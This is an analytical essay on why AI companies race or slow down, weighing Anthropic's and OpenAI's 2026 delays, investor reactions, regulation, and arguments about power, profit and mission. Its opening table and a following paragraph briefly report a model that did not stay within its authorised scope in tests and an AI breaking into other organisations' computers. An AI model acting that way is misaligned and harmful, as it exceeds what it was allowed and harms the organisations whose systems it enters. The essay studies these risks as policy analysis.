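| September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests |
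| November | Anthropic | Delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January |

Semafor reported that Anthropic, under its February policy, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company would behave this way if it thought its rivals would race whatever it did, as in the two-country game. It also means the earlier promise lasted only until keeping it seemed likely to hurt the company.

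OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence about its motives. OpenAI says the September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But an AI that breaks into other organisations' computers is a legal and commercial problem as well as a safety one, so a company that cared only about profit might have paused too.

Anthropic's November delay is more revealing, because Amodei said no particular incident had caused it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees off teams that make its models more capable and onto work such as alignment. Amodei says Anthropic will wait longer if its safety measures aren't good enough by January.

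The sacrifice is still fairly small. Anthropic has continued small-scale research during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving, about twice as fast as a year earlier, its models' ability to do well-specified tasks. At that pace, even a year with six weeks lost would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

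Investors didn't punish the company for the delay either. Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the price later dipped below the initial $83. It rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay. The delay may not have caused the rise, since investors were also reacting to his remark that Claude, Anthropic's AI, had helped the company replace outside software with its own. Shares in several software companies fell that day.

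Letting outsiders in may prove a bigger sacrifice than waiting six weeks. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had nearly the same access to new models as Anthropic's employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. They could notice if the company broke its promises. The same article says that Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing more powerful models after the September essay. The companies have made some sacrifices for safety, but none has given up its position among the leading developers.

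### Reactions to power and reactions to harm

If the balancing argument applies to companies, their growing power should provoke opposition even when they mean well. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar argument about people who work on AI safety. He calls a group structurally power-seeking if its actions greatly increase its power, even if its members are unselfish. Such a group might raise a lot of money, seek influence in government or keep its research secret. Outsiders can't easily tell it from a selfish group doing the same things, so they judge it by its effect on the balance of power and push back. Eyre Crowe reasoned similarly about the German navy in 1907. Ngo thinks that most big companies, and AI companies especially, are also strongly power-seeking in this sense.

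Some people saw a bid for power in the proposal for restraint in Amodei's September essay, a reaction that fits Ngo's argument well. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called it an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony". Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported independent evaluators but said a handful of organisations must not control AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to entrusting Amodei with so much power, and noted that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei had written that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice anyone's "commercial advantage". Such terms make companies more likely to agree to a slowdown, but they would also let the leader keep its lead.

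Fear of harm explains most of the official action better. In 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, California and New York adopted laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators mainly feared that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. California places more duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue because their models are likely to be the most dangerous.

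In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over safety. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". They object to the AI's power, regardless of who owns it.

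Some of the pressure has come from inside the companies. Employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. These people weren't balancing against a rival, and many stood to gain from their employers' success, so their warnings are hard to explain as a struggle over power.

Fear of power and fear of harm are hard to separate completely, since an accident is more frightening when a powerful company causes it. But the clearest reactions to the companies' power have so far been words, and none has visibly driven away customers. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in September, compared with just over $20 billion in 2025. The backlash could still come later, as it did for Standard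 Oil. The new Congress will have a Democratic majority and may be more willing to regulate AI, but President Trump could veto its bills.

### Companies that race to survive

A company that races only to stay in business should want a slowdown that applies to everyone, because it needs less power when its competitors have less. But it can't see what they are doing. OpenAI makes this point in a statement of 30 November, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's plan for shared limits doesn't say who would check them or what would happen to a company that broke them. OpenAI proposes to measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify its figures because it calculates them with internal code.

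Embedded evaluators and laws with penalties would help. Amodei thinks the companies also need the government's support, because some agreements to slow down could break competition law. Altman says they can begin without waiting for an exemption. Until companies can check on each other, the self-defeat argument gives each of them a reason to seek an agreement, but only a weak reason to stop alone. Anthropic's delay suggests that a company can slow down at least a little without being ruined.

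A company's survival also matters less to its leaders than they sometimes imply. If an AI company fails, its engineers will find other jobs and its founders will probably still be rich, as Rockefeller was after the courts broke up Standard Oil. A founder who accepted a real risk of human extinction to save a company would repeat the mistake of Japan's leaders in 1941, who treated the survival of their empire as the survival of their nation.

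### Fear of a worse winner

The argument applies most directly to people who race because they fear someone else. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google. People who had left OpenAI, partly over safety, started Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after losing the struggle for control of OpenAI. Each company was supposed to make a bad outcome less likely, but it also gave the others another competitor to worry about. Some of these companies would probably have appeared anyway, since there was a lot of money to make. Still, this history is discouraging for anyone who wanted to avoid a reckless race.

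OpenAI, however, says that competition helps prevent power from becoming concentrated in one organisation, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Several rivals may be safer than one if the main danger is a dictator, but more rivals make things worse if it is an AI that nobody can control, as they do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. OpenAI's founders feared both, so adding a competitor reduced one danger while increasing the other.

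A developer that races because it fears a worse winner has little reason to stop if that rival would race anyway. But it does have a reason to make the rival's behaviour easier to check, and to avoid exaggerating how close the rival is to winning.

### The developers' best reply

Amodei replies to critics that the danger depends on how developers build AI and how governments regulate it, and that if careful people leave the field, less careful people will build the same technology. He thinks Anthropic can reduce the total risk by competing, even though it also builds dangerous systems.

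Suppose a careful company has a 30% chance of building superintelligence first. The chance of disaster is 10% if it wins and 20% if a rival does. If the company stays out, the chance of disaster is 20%. If it competes, the chance falls to 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20%, or 17%. However, its participation may speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety. If every company's risk rises by more than about 18% in relative terms, for example from 10% to 12%, the benefit disappears.

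Amodei's Race to the Top would strengthen the case for competing. If rivals copied the careful company's methods and reduced their own risk from 20% to 16%, the overall chance of disaster would be 14.2%. The faster race would then have to raise everyone's risk by about 41% to cancel the benefit. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's strategy makes other companies race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so copying them doesn't help enough. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can influence its rivals from second place, though less strongly. This seems right, and it makes the case for being near the frontier stronger than the case for leading it. The self-defeat argument therefore gives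 people with this motive a reason to slow down whenever their lead speeds up the race more than it improves safety. Anthropic's delay is at least consistent with that.

### Profit, glory and a mission

Luke Kemp takes a much less charitable view of the companies. He told the *Guardian* in 2025 that a few wealthy and secretive groups, including big technology companies, create the gravest global dangers as they compete for profit and power and hide the risks. The charge of secrecy only partly fits AI companies, since their leaders often warn the public about their own products. But competition for status may well matter. Kemp told The Great Simplification that the desire for status is one root of dominance hierarchies. He thinks evolution favoured this desire, because studies of traditional societies have found that people with more status have more children who survive to adulthood.

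If he is right about the motive, telling these people that they are endangering themselves may not deter them. An executive might think that racing adds two percentage points to his own chance of dying in a disaster, and accept that risk for a fortune and a place in history. He has not defeated his own purpose. The objection to his choice is that it exposes billions of other people to the same danger without their consent.

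Law can reach the profit motive in a way the self-defeat argument can't. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every safety rule. Liability makes harming other people expensive for the company, but it works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.

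A mission is harder to classify. Amodei says that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he wants AI to speed up medical research. For someone with this goal, delay means more deaths, but a disaster could permanently destroy all the benefits. If AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, a year's delay would lose about 1% of them, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing everything by about one percentage point. Developers who care about all future patients therefore have a reason to slow down if they think the extra time would make AI even slightly safer, but those who care mainly about people who are ill now have much less reason to wait.

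### People who want control

Musk's bid for control of OpenAI failed and left him with less influence over the company than he had started with. His colleagues rejected his terms, and he resigned as co-chair within five months. But he kept his wealth and later founded a rival that he did control. Like the rulers who seized complete power, people who want to control AI have more reason to fear a failed attempt than a successful one, unless the AI itself escapes their control.

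Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up their own shares and make themselves easy to fire, rather than trying to convince Musk that absolute power would be bad for him. They wanted a structure in which nobody could become a dictator. OpenAI's non-profit board, which by then included Sutskever, tested such a structure in November 2023 by dismissing Altman. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back in his job within five days.
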